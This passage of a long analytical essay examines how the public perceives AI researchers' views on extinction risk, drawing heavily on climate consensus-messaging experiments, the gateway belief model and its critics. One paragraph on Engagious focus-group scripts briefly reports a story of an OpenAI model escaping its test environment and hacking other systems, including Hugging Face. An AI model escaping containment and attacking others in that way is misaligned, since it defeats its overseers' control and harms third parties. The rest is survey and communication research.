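Some of these errors may arise because outspoken people seem more numerous than they are. Michael and colleagues suggest this explanation for their field's rules on anonymous peer review, which critics had attacked intensely on Twitter. Respondents guessed that about 51% supported the rules, but 63% did. The public depends even more on whoever appears in the news. Two of the best-known computer scientists on the subject are Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and LeCun, who,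 as Field notes, thinks it is effectively zero. Someone who has heard only one of them has little basis for guessing what the thousands of experts between those extremes think.

On the most relevant questions, NLP researchers seem to have judged each other well. Of those surveyed, 58% said artificial general intelligence should be a significant priority for the field, and the guesses were also close to an even split. The average guess was that 49% believed language models could understand language, and 51% did. Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers knew their field was divided. That may be right, but five of the average guesses in the paper lie between 47% and 51%, while the true shares for those statements range from 17% to 67%. People who guess near the middle on every question will be right whenever opinion is split. Some guesses were further from the middle. For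 example, respondents underestimated how many researchers believed language software will need explicit linguistic structure, which was half of the field.

Hendrycks's complaint about the "handful of doomers" concerned this sort of error. The 2022 survey gives it little support, since respondents did not underestimate their colleagues' interest in the risks and benefits of general AI by much. But the survey had no question about extinction, and it predated ChatGPT and the open letters. Researchers may have misjudged each other's views on extinction more, since few of them discussed it openly.

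Most of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues asked attributed people's concerns about AI largely to misunderstandings of the research. That does not show that the public is wrong about researchers' opinions, because a person can misunderstand how language models work and still know that many of the people who build them are uneasy.

### Whether the warnings are sincere

The nearest evidence from the general public is a poll about whether industry leaders mean what they say. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could ultimately kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products appear more powerful or important,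 and roughly a quarter took neither position. The margin of error was 2.2 points, so chance cannot account for the gap between the first two groups.

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, called the sceptics a loud minority and concluded that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". The description of the sceptics is fair, but the conclusion goes too far, because half is not most of the public, and people can think a speaker is sincere but mistaken. The choice between belief and marketing is also a little artificial, because a chief executive can fear a technology and also notice that the fear makes the product sound impressive.

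Whether people think an AI leader's warnings are sincere doesn't show how many experts they think share the concern. Someone who thinks Dario Amodei of Anthropic honestly fears extinction, but is an eccentric whom most researchers ignore, would call the warnings genuine and might guess that only 10% of experts agree. Someone who thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI talks about extinction to impress investors, but that most university researchers are quietly terrified, would call the warnings marketing and might guess 80%. If the public resembled these two people, the sincerity question would give the wrong impression of what people think experts in general believe.

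The phrase "AI leaders" also suggests a different group, the heads of a few companies, whereas a survey of AI researchers covers thousands of people, many of them at universities. A warning can occasionally include a claim about other people's views. Landymore reports that a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 said the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Someone who trusts him learns about his former colleagues' views as well as his own, but still has little reason to change their estimate of what a computer vision group in Lyon or Seoul believes.

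People may judge both experts' character and their subject from the same message. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) proposes that messages about scientific consensus tell people about climate scientists' traits as well as about the climate, and examines the idea in a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans. For AI, a pollster would have to ask separately whether the experts are honest, whether they are right and how many of them agree, because one answer does not determine the others. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two weeks after the *Politico* poll, only 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. If about half think these leaders' warnings are genuine, many must think so without trusting the leaders.

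### Why people's own worry is a poor substitute

The same Quinnipiac poll found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. People can worry about AI because of films, their own use of chatbots or news of an accident, without having any view about what researchers think, so this finding does not prove that the experts' message had reached them.

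Some of the most persuasive material doesn't mention expert opinion. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they listened. In July the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the company Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the firm reports that catastrophic risk now seemed plausible to them. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, so the story may not explain the whole effect. Even so, listeners could become much more worried without learning what any researcher believed.

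People who worry about extinction from AI are probably more likely than others to think experts share that worry, partly because of projection, the tendency to assume that other people share one's own view. A well-known form of projection is the false consensus effect. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, students who agreed to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board expected most other students to agree too, while those who refused expected most to refuse. People can easily project their views onto AI experts because few people know one and most have little to go on but their own judgement. Anyone who thinks their own view is sensible will expect sensible experts to share it.

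Research on perceived consensus is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. In climate and vaccine surveys, people who think more scientists agree are also more likely to hold the scientists' view themselves. Some of them may have held the view first and assumed that scientists shared it. This projection could also explain why one vaccine study found the correlation but no evidence of a causal effect, though trust in scientists could produce the same pattern.

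Projection, or assuming that others share one's own view, distorts the average guess more when the public guesses about researchers than when researchers guess about each other. In one case, 17% of NLP researchers agreed that existing techniques could solve practically any problem in language software. If they had all assumed that everyone agreed with them, 17% would have guessed 100% and the rest would have guessed zero, giving a correct average of 17%. Their actual average guess was 47%, so the error must have some other cause, such as the influence of outspoken people or a habit of guessing near the middle.

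The public's errors do not cancel, because people are guessing about a group other than their own. Suppose that people who worry about extinction guess that 60% of AI researchers share their fear, and people who do not worry guess 30%. If 40% of the public is worried, the average guess is 42%. If an alarming year raises the worried share to 70%, the average guess rises to 51%, even though the public has learned nothing about researchers and no researcher has changed their mind. A pollster tracking perceived consensus would wrongly report that the experts' message was spreading.

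An experiment could measure how strongly this happens. Researchers could give half of the participants an account of the Hugging Face incident with no expert opinions in it, then ask everybody what share of AI researchers fear extinction. If those who read the account guessed higher, worry would be a plausible cause, but they might also have reasonably inferred that the incident had alarmed researchers. A scene from *The Terminator* would make a cleaner test, because it might frighten people but contains no news about AI that could have changed a researcher's mind.

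## How consensus messages work in climate research

Climate researchers have mostly studied whether learning what experts believe changes people's own views. They tell people how many scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, then check whether those who correct their estimate also become more worried and want more done. The influence may also run the other way, because people who worry about a danger may assume that experts worry too.

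Most of this work tests the gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and three colleagues proposed in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*. In the model, someone reads a message, typically that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate. She had thought the figure was about 70%, so she raises her estimate. The higher estimate makes her surer that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause, and it makes her worry more. Her beliefs and worry then make her more willing to support action. Perceived consensus is the "gateway" because, in the original model, the message affects her other beliefs, her worry and her support for action only by changing her estimate of how many scientists agree.

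In theory, consensus messages work because most people can't check climate science for themselves and treat agreement among experts as a sign that the experts are right. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019) also point out in *The Gateway Belief Model* that people find it less threatening to change their minds about what scientists think than about politics. A conservative American can accept that nearly all climate scientists think humans are causing climate change without feeling that he has changed political sides.

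### How an effect shrinks along the chain

An indirect effect is the part of an effect that passes through intermediate steps, and researchers calculate it by multiplying the links. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which people give every answer on a scale from 0 to 100. A message raises the average estimate of scientific agreement by 10 points. Each extra point of perceived consensus adds 0.3 points of worry, so worry rises by 3 points. Each extra point of worry adds 0.2 points of support for action, so support rises by 0.6 points:

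10 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6

A ten-point change at the start of the chain produces little more than a half-point change at the end. If any link were zero, the product would be zero. When there are several routes, such as one through worry and another through the belief that humans are responsible, researchers multiply the links along each route and add the results.

The real links in the 2015 experiment, which had 1,104 American participants, were mostly weaker than these. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points relative to the comparison group. Each extra point of perceived consensus was associated with 0.12 points more belief that the climate is changing, 0.15 points more belief that humans cause it, and 0.07 points more worry. Each extra point of worry was associated with 0.19 points more support for action, and each extra point of either belief with 0.08 points more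 support. Both beliefs also increased worry slightly.

Multiplying the effects along each route and adding the results gives a rise in support of about half a point out of 100. *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* (2017), a later reply to a critic by the same researchers, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, reports a matching indirect effect of 0.50. Average support started at 75, so this effect would have raised it to 75.5.

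### What the experiments found

The 2015 experiment was poorly suited to detecting changes that small. Its designers wanted to compare ways of presenting the 97% figure, so they tested ten versions of the message, including plain text, pie charts and metaphors. For the gateway analysis, they combined the 989 people who had seen any version and compared them with only 115 who had seen no message, which made the comparison imprecise.

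Van der Linden and colleagues then repeated the study with 6,301 Americans and showed the message to half of them. To hide the study's purpose, they also asked about drunk-driving rules and the Apple Watch, and told participants that they would see a random statement from a large media database. Questions about a *Star Wars* film separated the message from the final questions. The average estimate of scientific agreement rose by 16.8 points in the message group and 0.6 in the other group. On seven-point scales, worry rose by 0.28 points in the message group and 0.18 in the other. Support for action rose by 0.11 and 0.03 points respectively, so the message itself added less than a tenth of a point.

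Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ran the widest test so far, reported in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. They recruited 10,527 people, mostly through social media and mailing lists. About a third read the usual 97% message. Another third read the same message plus a sentence saying that 88% of climate scientists agree that climate change is a crisis. The rest read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day, so all three groups saw the same high number. Adding the sentence about a crisis did not further increase worry, support for action or belief in a crisis. Participants had already guessed, on average, that 84% of climate scientists saw a crisis, so their estimates needed little correction.

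The table compares the standardised effects of the 97% message in the two large experiments, with 95% intervals for the 27-country test.

| Outcome | US, as published | US, recalculated | 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 (0.41 to 0.52) |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.12) |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15) |
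| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.10) |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) |

The published American effects look about twice as large as the others, but much of the difference comes from how they were calculated. The American team divided the effects by the spread of the *changes* between people's first and second answers, which is smaller than the spread of the answers themselves. The recalculated column uses the spread of the answers. This is the only option when people answer a question once, as they did for beliefs, worry and support in the 27-country test. Calculated this way, the two experiments nearly agree on those outcomes.

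The American and 27-country results still differ on perceived consensus, probably because the Americans started with lower estimates. Their initial average was 67%, 30 points below the figure in the message, while participants in the 27-country test began at 85%.

In both experiments, the first link is much stronger than the later ones. In the 27-country test, the message's effect on perceived consensus was nearly five times its largest effect on a belief and about nine times its effect on worry. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who read the 97% message would give the higher estimate of agreement about 63% of the time, but would be more worried only about 51% of the time. The interval for worry includes zero, so chance could explain that difference. The researchers found no direct effect on support for action, although the interval does not rule out a very small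 one.

The samples from the 27 countries do not represent those countries' populations. More than two-thirds of participants had a university degree, and only nine were from Lebanon. Većkalov and colleagues did not ask about beliefs, worry or support before showing participants the message, so they could not test whether changes in one led to changes in the next.

A replication in China, *The Gateway Belief Model* (2025), tested the chain in a national sample of 1,506 people. The message raised perceived consensus, the two beliefs about global warming, and support for action. The chain held only in part. Changes in perceived consensus directly predicted changes in attitudes to action, support for specific government policies, and what people intended to do themselves.

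The large American study also found a direct link between perceived consensus and support, which the original model had ruled out. In standardised units, the direct link was 0.06, and the link through beliefs and worry was 0.04. Van der Linden and colleagues take the direct link as further evidence that perceived consensus matters for support. They may be right, but the route in the original model then accounts for less than half of the total link.

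### Whether people really correct their estimates

Some of the rise in perceived consensus could be due to anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, reanalysed the 2015 data in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017) and found that the most common estimate rose from 50 to 97 percent, and that nearly a third of the message group answered exactly 97. He suggested that participants might be telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

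That explains some of the answers but not the whole effect. In the 27-country test, the comparison group had also just read "97%", about dentists, and its estimates of agreement among climate scientists were still lower. In an earlier experiment on genetically modified food, which van der Linden and colleagues cite in their reply, an unrelated high number had no effect on estimates of scientific agreement. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* uses data from the two large experiments to show that even if every answer at or near 97% came from memory or a wish to please, the message would still have made people's estimates more accurate than the comparison group's.

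*Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2015) found that Americans gave higher estimates of scientific agreement after reading a statement with a number than after reading one without.

People also lower their estimates of scientific agreement when they read a low figure. Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, told New Zealand psychology students that either 97% or 63% of climate scientists agreed. The average estimate rose from 79% to 92% among students who read the higher figure and fell from 79% to 67% among those who read the lower one.

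Other students in the experiment read that 63% of food scientists consider genetically modified food safe. Their average estimate hardly moved, from 64.0% to 64.3%, but the typical spread of their answers shrank from 24 points to 9. Students who had guessed far too high or too low moved towards the figure, but their changes cancelled out, so a pollster who looked only at averages would have concluded that the message did nothing. However, Kerr and Wilson had asked students to type the percentage back to show that they had read it, which must have made it easier to remember.

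### Running the chain in reverse

If perceived consensus is a gateway, persuading people that scientists disagree should make them less worried and less willing to support action. In *The Gateway (mis)Belief Model*, van der Linden tests this with data from two online studies of 207 and 755 Americans, some of whom had seen misinformation about climate change. The misinformation lowered viewers' estimates of scientific agreement, and lower estimates were associated with weaker beliefs about climate change and less support for action.

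The results only partly matched the original model. Misinformation directly reduced several of the later outcomes in both studies, but it affected them indirectly only in the larger one. The studies also made different comparisons, according to PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model*. In the first, both groups saw a consensus message before any misinformation, which may have weakened the misinformation's effect. In the second, the comparison group saw nothing about climate.

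Even a complete match would have been hard to interpret, because misinformation that denies the human causes of climate change may persuade people directly, whatever they think scientists believe. Their support for action would then fall even if perceived consensus played no part. Kerr and Wilson's message with the 63% figure avoids this problem because it changes only the reported level of agreement. The result clearly shows that perceived consensus can fall as well as rise. Kerr and Wilson also report that the 97% messages increased students' own agreement with the scientists through perceived consensus, but they caution that a single message may have only a limited effect.

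### Kahan's objections

Kahan thought that the 2015 experiment did not support its published conclusions. The paper's table of changes in belief, worry and support combined the message group with the comparison group, so readers could not see what the message had added. When he separated the groups, he found that support for action had risen by only 2.1 points more in the message group, on a scale of 0 to 100. The 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 4.7, so the result is compatible with either no effect or a modest one. The message raised worry by 2.8 points and belief in human causes by 3.9. Chance was unlikely to explain these two differences, but Kahan considered both too small to matter.

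Van der Linden and colleagues blamed the small comparison group and pointed to their study of 6,301 people, in which the message affected every outcome. Kahan had already objected that a large enough sample makes even a trivial difference statistically significant. The larger study did find an effect among Americans, but the difference in support was 0.08 points on a seven-point scale, which leaves Kahan's objection about size unresolved.

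Whether these effects are large is partly a matter of judgement. Van der Linden and colleagues argue that one short sentence could hardly have a larger effect, that the sentence does not mention policy, and that small changes add up across a population. They calculate that an effect of 0.15 would move public support from 50% to 54%, which is enough to decide a close vote. But the effect on support in their own study was 0.09, which the same conversion turns into only two or three percentage points. The study also measured support by asking participants whether "people should be doing more or less" about climate change, which differs from a vote and does not mention any policy or its cost.

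Kahan also doubted that effects measured in an experiment would carry over to public life, where people hear competing claims for years and their friends and neighbours judge which side they are on by what they say about climate change. He therefore called for studies in natural settings, and he cited an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov. Immediately after receiving a consensus message, Americans in that experiment were more inclined to think that humans were changing the climate, but no more supportive of climate policies. Six months later, their estimates of the human role no longer differed significantly from their original ones.

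His opponents reply that organised misinformation has limited the message's effect. They cite American survey data in which awareness of the consensus and belief in human-caused climate change rose together over six years. That trend fits the model, but it doesn't show which belief changed the other, or whether something else, such as hotter summers or news coverage, changed both.

*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017) tested the consensus message alongside a real petition claiming that no consensus exists. Most of the message's effect disappeared when participants read both, but warning them about such misinformation preserved up to two-thirds of it. These results support Kahan's concern about competing messages and suggest a partial remedy. It is less clear whether either effect lasts. Većkalov and colleagues cite studies that still detected higher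 perceived consensus days or weeks after a message, well short of Deryugina and Shurchkov's six months.

*Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information* (Rode, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021) tested a consensus message in a news story, which is closer to how people normally encounter such figures. Some of the 1,048 American participants saw an article, styled as an Associated Press report, about climate change making beer more expensive. One version included two sentences about the scientific consensus near the end. These raised perceived consensus about as much as a bare statement of the 97% figure did. Neither the article nor the statement changed any other attitude to climate change. Participants had to stay on the article's page for at least a minute, so ordinary readers might not notice the two sentences.

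Studies have mostly not supported an important prediction of Kahan's own theory, that news of a scientific consensus would drive liberals and conservatives further apart because people would accept or reject it according to their cultural loyalties. In the large American study, conservatives raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than liberals did, probably because they started lower, at 62% compared with 76% for liberals. Right-leaning people and those who distrusted climate scientists also raised their estimates in the 27-country test. One earlier study had found that consensus messages backfired among Americans with strong free-market views, but a larger follow-up did not find this.

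### Asking for a guess first

In many of these experiments, people guess how many scientists agree, read the true figure and then answer again. Someone who guesses 65% and then reads 97% can see that she was wrong. Većkalov and colleagues used this "estimate and reveal" technique because it makes the message more effective. People who see the same figure on a poster have usually not guessed first, so a poster may have less effect than these experiments suggest.

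In 2021, the communication researchers Chinn and Hart, who had found mixed effects in their own experiment, suggested that some of the positive results might come from asking people the same question before and after the message. Van der Linden, Goldberg and colleagues replied in *The Effects of Consensus Messages and the Importance of a Pre-Test* (2021) that there was no convincing case for dropping the first question. Asking twice gives more precise results, and the gateway model is about change, which researchers cannot measure in a person who answers only once.

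Asking people to guess the consensus first can make the measured effect more precise, but it may also inflate that effect. Researchers can test for this by randomly assigning who gets the first question. In one of its experiments on vaccines, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* compared both designs, and perceived consensus rose by around 10 percentage points in each. In that experiment, at least, people did not need to guess first to correct their view of scientists.

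Asking people for their view beforehand can also make a consensus message look less effective. *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging* (2021), an experiment on medicinal cannabis, found that being asked first changed how people responded to the messages. Many of those who answered twice became less convinced that cannabis is an effective treatment. This happened in all three groups, including the one that had read no consensus message. Since an initial question can distort the result in either direction, researchers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

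The effects on beliefs and policy support are already tiny, so even a small distortion could matter. Rode and colleagues asked their participants only once and found no effect beyond perceived consensus. This could be because the first question produced the later effects in other studies, or because a sample of about a thousand was too small to detect them.

### Whether the middle step causes the last

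The most serious problem with the gateway model is the evidence for its later links. Random assignment shows that the message raised perceived consensus, but researchers do not randomly choose whose estimates rise. The next step, mediation analysis, therefore relies on a correlation: people whose estimates rose more also tended to become more worried.

Suppose two people read the message. One, who is trusting and tends to take a survey's topics seriously, raises her estimate by 25 points and her worry by 5. The other is suspicious and changes neither answer. A mediation analysis would count this pair as evidence that perceived consensus increases worry. But the first person's trusting nature might have raised both answers, and correcting her estimate alone might not have changed her worry. Measuring changes instead of single answers controls for lasting differences in how worried people are,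 but not for differences in how readily they change their answers.

Kahan made a version of this objection when he called the later links in the 2015 model mere correlations. Van der Linden and colleagues answered that every variable in the model was a change measured within an experiment, and that they had predicted the order of the steps from earlier research. They had also found no sign that the message affected beliefs and worry by another route once they accounted for perceived consensus. This fits the model, but it would also happen if a trusting nature led people to change both their estimate of the consensus and their own beliefs and worry, because the analysis would then attribute to perceived consensus a change it did not cause.

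In a review of the gateway belief model, van der Linden (2021) repeats an earlier argument that a consensus message can have an indirect effect on support even when it has no detectable overall effect. This is statistically correct, because a small total effect is easy to miss and effects through two routes can cancel each other out. The argument answers critics who say that there is nothing to explain unless support rises, but it does not show that perceived consensus caused anything. Van der Linden and colleagues (2019) concede that they could not establish that changes in belief cause support for action. To establish that, researchers would have to run separate experiments that change beliefs or worry directly and then measure support.

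The message may also affect people in ways that the model leaves out, for example by changing how they see the scientists. Some may resent being pushed, a response psychologists call reactance. A 2019 study by Ma and colleagues found that reactance gave consensus messages a negative indirect effect on policy support. The same message can therefore increase support through perceived consensus and reduce it through reactance, so studies that each examine one of these effects can report opposite results and both be right. As Rode (2022) points out, Ma and colleagues' result leaves open whether support rises or falls overall, which anyone deciding whether to send the message needs to know.

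### The effect on what people want done

Većkalov and colleagues summarise two analyses that pooled the results of many earlier experiments. The first put the effect on perceived consensus at 0.56, and both put the effect on people's own beliefs and worry between 0.09 and 0.12. The second found no effect on support for public action, although it also included other kinds of climate message. A German study by Tschötschel, Schuck and colleagues (2021), *Climate change policy support, intended behaviour change, and their drivers largely unaffected*, found that consensus messages made little difference to which policies people supported or how they planned to behave.

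There is strong evidence that consensus messages lead people to correct their estimate of scientific agreement. The effect holds in the United States, in China and in samples from 27 countries, among conservatives as well as liberals, and after researchers allow for people who merely repeat the number. There is also fairly good evidence that the messages move people's own beliefs about the climate slightly towards the consensus. There is only weak evidence that they increase support for climate action. Where researchers found an increase, as in the large American study, it was very small and measured minutes after a single message. The 27-country test and the German study found little or no increase.

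## Consensus messages where experts agree less

Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming did little more than correct their estimates of that agreement. A similar message about AI would have to describe a divided field. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only about half of the researchers who replied gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a comparably bad outcome.

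### Forecasts instead of facts

The usual climate message reports that scientists agree on a fact about the present, that humans are changing the climate. A reader who trusts scientists can conclude that this is almost certainly true. It is harder to know what to conclude from "47% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment". A reader who adopts the researchers' median answer will put the chance at 5%, and one who adopts their mean will put it at 16%. A reader who already thought extinction likely could accept the whole message and end up less worried.

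Other statements about AI report what experts think should be a priority, a judgement that depends on both the facts and what matters. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found that adding a sentence about a climate crisis made people more confident in their estimates of how many scientists believe there is one, but had no other benefit. Participants had already guessed nearly the right figure, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to an expert judgement that surprised them.

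A consensus figure near the middle of the range can also raise some people's estimates and lower others'. The climate message raises nearly every estimate because almost everyone guesses below 97%. But suppose half of an audience thinks that 20% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster, and the other half thinks that 80% do. If everyone then reads and accepts the figure of 47%, the first half's estimate rises by 27 points and the second half's falls by 33. The average estimate drops from 50% to 47%, so the message slightly reduces perceived consensus even though it corrects everyone.

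Even if everyone's initial guess is too low, correcting it may raise support for action very little. At the rate found in the 2015 American climate experiment, raising the average guess about AI researchers from 30% to 47% would add about 0.7 points to support on a scale of 0 to 100.

Climate messages also answered opponents who claimed that scientists were divided over whether humans cause warming. The *Consensus Handbook* (2024) identifies these opponents as fossil fuel groups, conservative think tanks and political strategists. The percentage of climate scientists who agree can show that the claim is false, but AI researchers are in fact divided over extinction.

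People may also trust AI experts less from the start. *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts*, an article on ScienceBlog, suggests that building trust in AI scientists may take different strategies from traditional science communication. But people may resist consensus messages about AI less wherever AI divides the parties less than climate change does. An American experiment found that party identity, and especially the politicisation of science, can limit the effect of consensus statements about climate change.

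### Nuclear power, where about two-thirds agree

An American experiment published in 2026 tested a consensus message about a smaller majority, the 65% of scientists who supported expanding nuclear energy. The researchers asked 1,634 people, 55% Democrats and 45% Republicans, to guess what share of a group supported the expansion. Some guessed about scientists, and others about their own party or the opposing one. Participants then saw the group's actual figure for five seconds and guessed again.

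That number has some of the same weaknesses as the figures on AI. It came from a 2015 report on members of a large American scientific association, many of whom do not work on nuclear power. It was about ten years old, and it describes a policy preference, which depends on values as well as evidence.

A message reporting less than 90% agreement can still change what people think experts believe. Participants who read about scientists raised their estimates by about nine points more than those who read about a party. Since the average rise across all participants was 6.7 points, the scientists' figure must have raised estimates by about 12 points and the party figures by about three.

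The later results are harder to interpret. The more participants raised their estimates, the less favourably they rated nuclear energy on qualities such as safety, cleanliness and cost, and the less they trusted scientists. The message had an estimated indirect effect on attitudes of −0.11 points on a seven-point scale (95% interval −0.16 to −0.06). The researchers suggest the message may have backfired, perhaps because people felt bad when they discovered a gap in their knowledge.

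A simpler explanation is that people who disliked nuclear power started with lower estimates, so theirs rose more. A woman who distrusts it might assume that scientists do too and guess 30%, then raise her estimate by 35 points after the message. An enthusiast who guessed 80% would lower his by 15. The biggest rise would then go with the worst attitude, even though the message changed neither person's attitude. The researchers asked about attitudes only after the message, so they cannot rule this out. They also report that larger rises went with *better* attitudes, but the test they used for that can show only that answers differed, not in which direction.

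Every participant read a figure, so the experiment cannot show whether learning about the 65% made people like nuclear power more or less than if they had read none.

Conservatives raised their estimates less than liberals did, whereas in the large American climate study conservatives raised theirs more. The researchers attribute this to conservatives' scepticism about scientific expertise. Alternatively, conservatives may have had less to correct. In a poll the researchers cite, 60% of Republicans favoured nuclear energy, compared with 39% of Democrats, and people who like a technology may assume scientists like it too.

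### Telling people that scientists agree on AI's benefits

The closest test on AI comes from *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI*, published in *Science Communication* in February 2026. It reports two preregistered experiments, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans in advance. The messages described scientific agreement about AI that benefits society and did not concern extinction.

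The messages increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it only indirectly. They raised perceived consensus, which was linked to favourable beliefs and hope, and these in turn were linked to support and willingness to raise awareness. As in the climate experiments, the links after perceived consensus are only correlations.

The route also depended on "collective scientific efficacy", the perceived ability of scientists to work together effectively. Favourable beliefs mattered more among people who rated this ability low, and hope mattered more among those who rated it high. That makes some sense, since a person who doubts that scientists can cooperate may accept that AI could help cure diseases without feeling hopeful that it will.

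A warning about extinction would have to work through worry, which climate messages barely changed. Confidence in scientists might matter here too, but in a different way, and the two experiments don't show whether it does. Hearing that many researchers are worried might lead people to support safety research if they believe researchers can work together to make AI safe. It might instead lead to resignation, or to support for stopping development altogether, among people who think researchers cannot cooperate.

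A message about risk would also need a different measure of success. An experiment on benefits succeeds if people want more AI research, but someone convinced of the danger might want less of it, or more research on safety only. Both messages can be honest, since a person can expect great benefits from AI and also see a 10% chance of disaster.

### What hearing about dissent does

People who see a figure of 47% also learn that many experts disagree. In a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014, *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*) found that even a small sceptical minority of scientists was enough to make people doubt that an environmental problem existed and to reduce support for addressing it. Support was highest when participants read nothing about the scientific debate.

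Aklin and Urpelainen conclude that people assume a very high consensus by default. This is hard to reconcile with the large American climate study, in which people's first guess at the consensus averaged only 67%. Perhaps people take agreement for granted until someone asks them for a number. If people already assume that most AI researchers fear extinction, campaigners who publicize the true figure could end up with less support than if they had said nothing.

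Kerr and Wilson give some reason to expect a weaker effect. The New Zealand students who read the 63% figure lowered their estimates of the climate consensus, but their own belief in human-caused climate change averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale, the same as in the comparison group. Those who read the 97% figure averaged 5.47. But most of the students already accepted climate change, presumably for other reasons.

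On genetically modified food, the students were less certain what experts thought, and the message had a larger effect. Belief that the food is safe averaged 4.37 among those who read that 97% of food scientists agree, compared with 4.02 among those who read nothing, a standardised effect of about 0.3. Expert opinion may matter more on subjects where people have little other information, and extinction from AI could be one of them. But Kerr and Wilson chose 97% to match the climate message and acknowledge that it probably does not reflect actual agreement on the food's safety, whereas an honest message about AI researchers would have to use the real figure.

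Other research suggests that percentages affect people's view of the experts more than their view of the subject. *"Counting votes" in public responses to scientific disputes* (2018) describes an experiment on disputes over topics such as dietary salt and dark matter. The proportions on each side had an indirect effect on how much agreement people thought there was, and less effect on their attitudes to the topic or to science. All the effects were small.

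How scientists disagree may also matter. The student newspaper The Badger Herald reports on a study by the communication researchers Sedona Chinn and Sol Hart in which disagreement and incivility made people less attentive to research and less accepting of its results. Disagreement also lowered people's trust in scientists.

Whether dissent should make people doubt the majority is a separate question. The philosopher Dellsén argues that some disagreement about whether humans are causing climate change gives laypeople more reason to believe that they are. One possible reason is that dissent is a sign that scientists think for themselves, which makes the number who agree much stronger evidence.

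Suppose 100 researchers answer a yes-or-no question. Each has a 55% chance of being right, nobody influences anybody else, and they split 60 to 40. The majority leads by 20, so the odds that it is right are

(0.55 ÷ 0.45)²⁰ ≈ 55 to 1

for someone who began undecided, which is a probability of 98%. Now suppose that only 20 of them think independently, that these split 12 to 8, and that each of the other 80 copies one of the 20 in the same proportions. The published split is still 60 to 40, but the real lead is only four. The odds fall to about 2.2 to 1, a probability of 69%.

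AI researchers read many of the same papers and listen to the same few famous colleagues, so their opinions are not independent. The calculation also works only for yes-or-no questions. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% is not predicting that it will happen, and would not be wrong if it didn't.

### One expert from each side

Most people learn of expert disagreement through two quotations in a news story. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this misleads readers who also see the correct numbers, using answers from a panel of leading American economists. The economists largely agreed on two statements, with 93% saying that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars, and 86% saying that letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits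 consumers. They were split on the other two. Only 40% blamed automation for stagnant wages, and 38% thought that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs.

Each of the 393 participants in the analysis saw one statement, with the exact percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed and were uncertain. Some also read a short comment from one economist on each side. On the carbon tax and taxi fares, the comments made people see much less agreement than the percentages alone did, and made them less likely to think that economists agreed enough to guide government policy. On wages and jobs, where economists were split, the comments made little difference.

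Koehler offers several possible reasons. Readers may not take into account that the dissenter was chosen *because* he dissents, or two opposing voices may make them think of an even split. Giving the numbers can still help. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes a study of climate coverage in which a statement emphasising the broader expert consensus reduced the weight people gave to climate change deniers.

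A programme that pairs Yampolskiy, who is almost certain of catastrophe, with LeCun, who dismisses it, would therefore probably do little to reduce perceived agreement on extinction. Such a pairing might reduce perceived agreement more on questions where researchers mostly agree, such as whether safety research deserves higher priority. About 70% think it does, which is between the levels of agreement on Koehler's two kinds of statement.

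Quoting two experts with moderate views can also mislead. In another of Koehler's experiments, participants judged films from a count of critics' positive, mixed and negative reviews. When they saw only the count, they rated agreement among the critics at 3.6 on average. Adding the most positive and most negative reviews lowered the rating to 2.5, while adding two typical reviews instead raised it to 4.5. A journalist who quotes two AI researchers who both put the risk at "about 5%" could easily make the field look more united than it is.

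### Choosing which number to report

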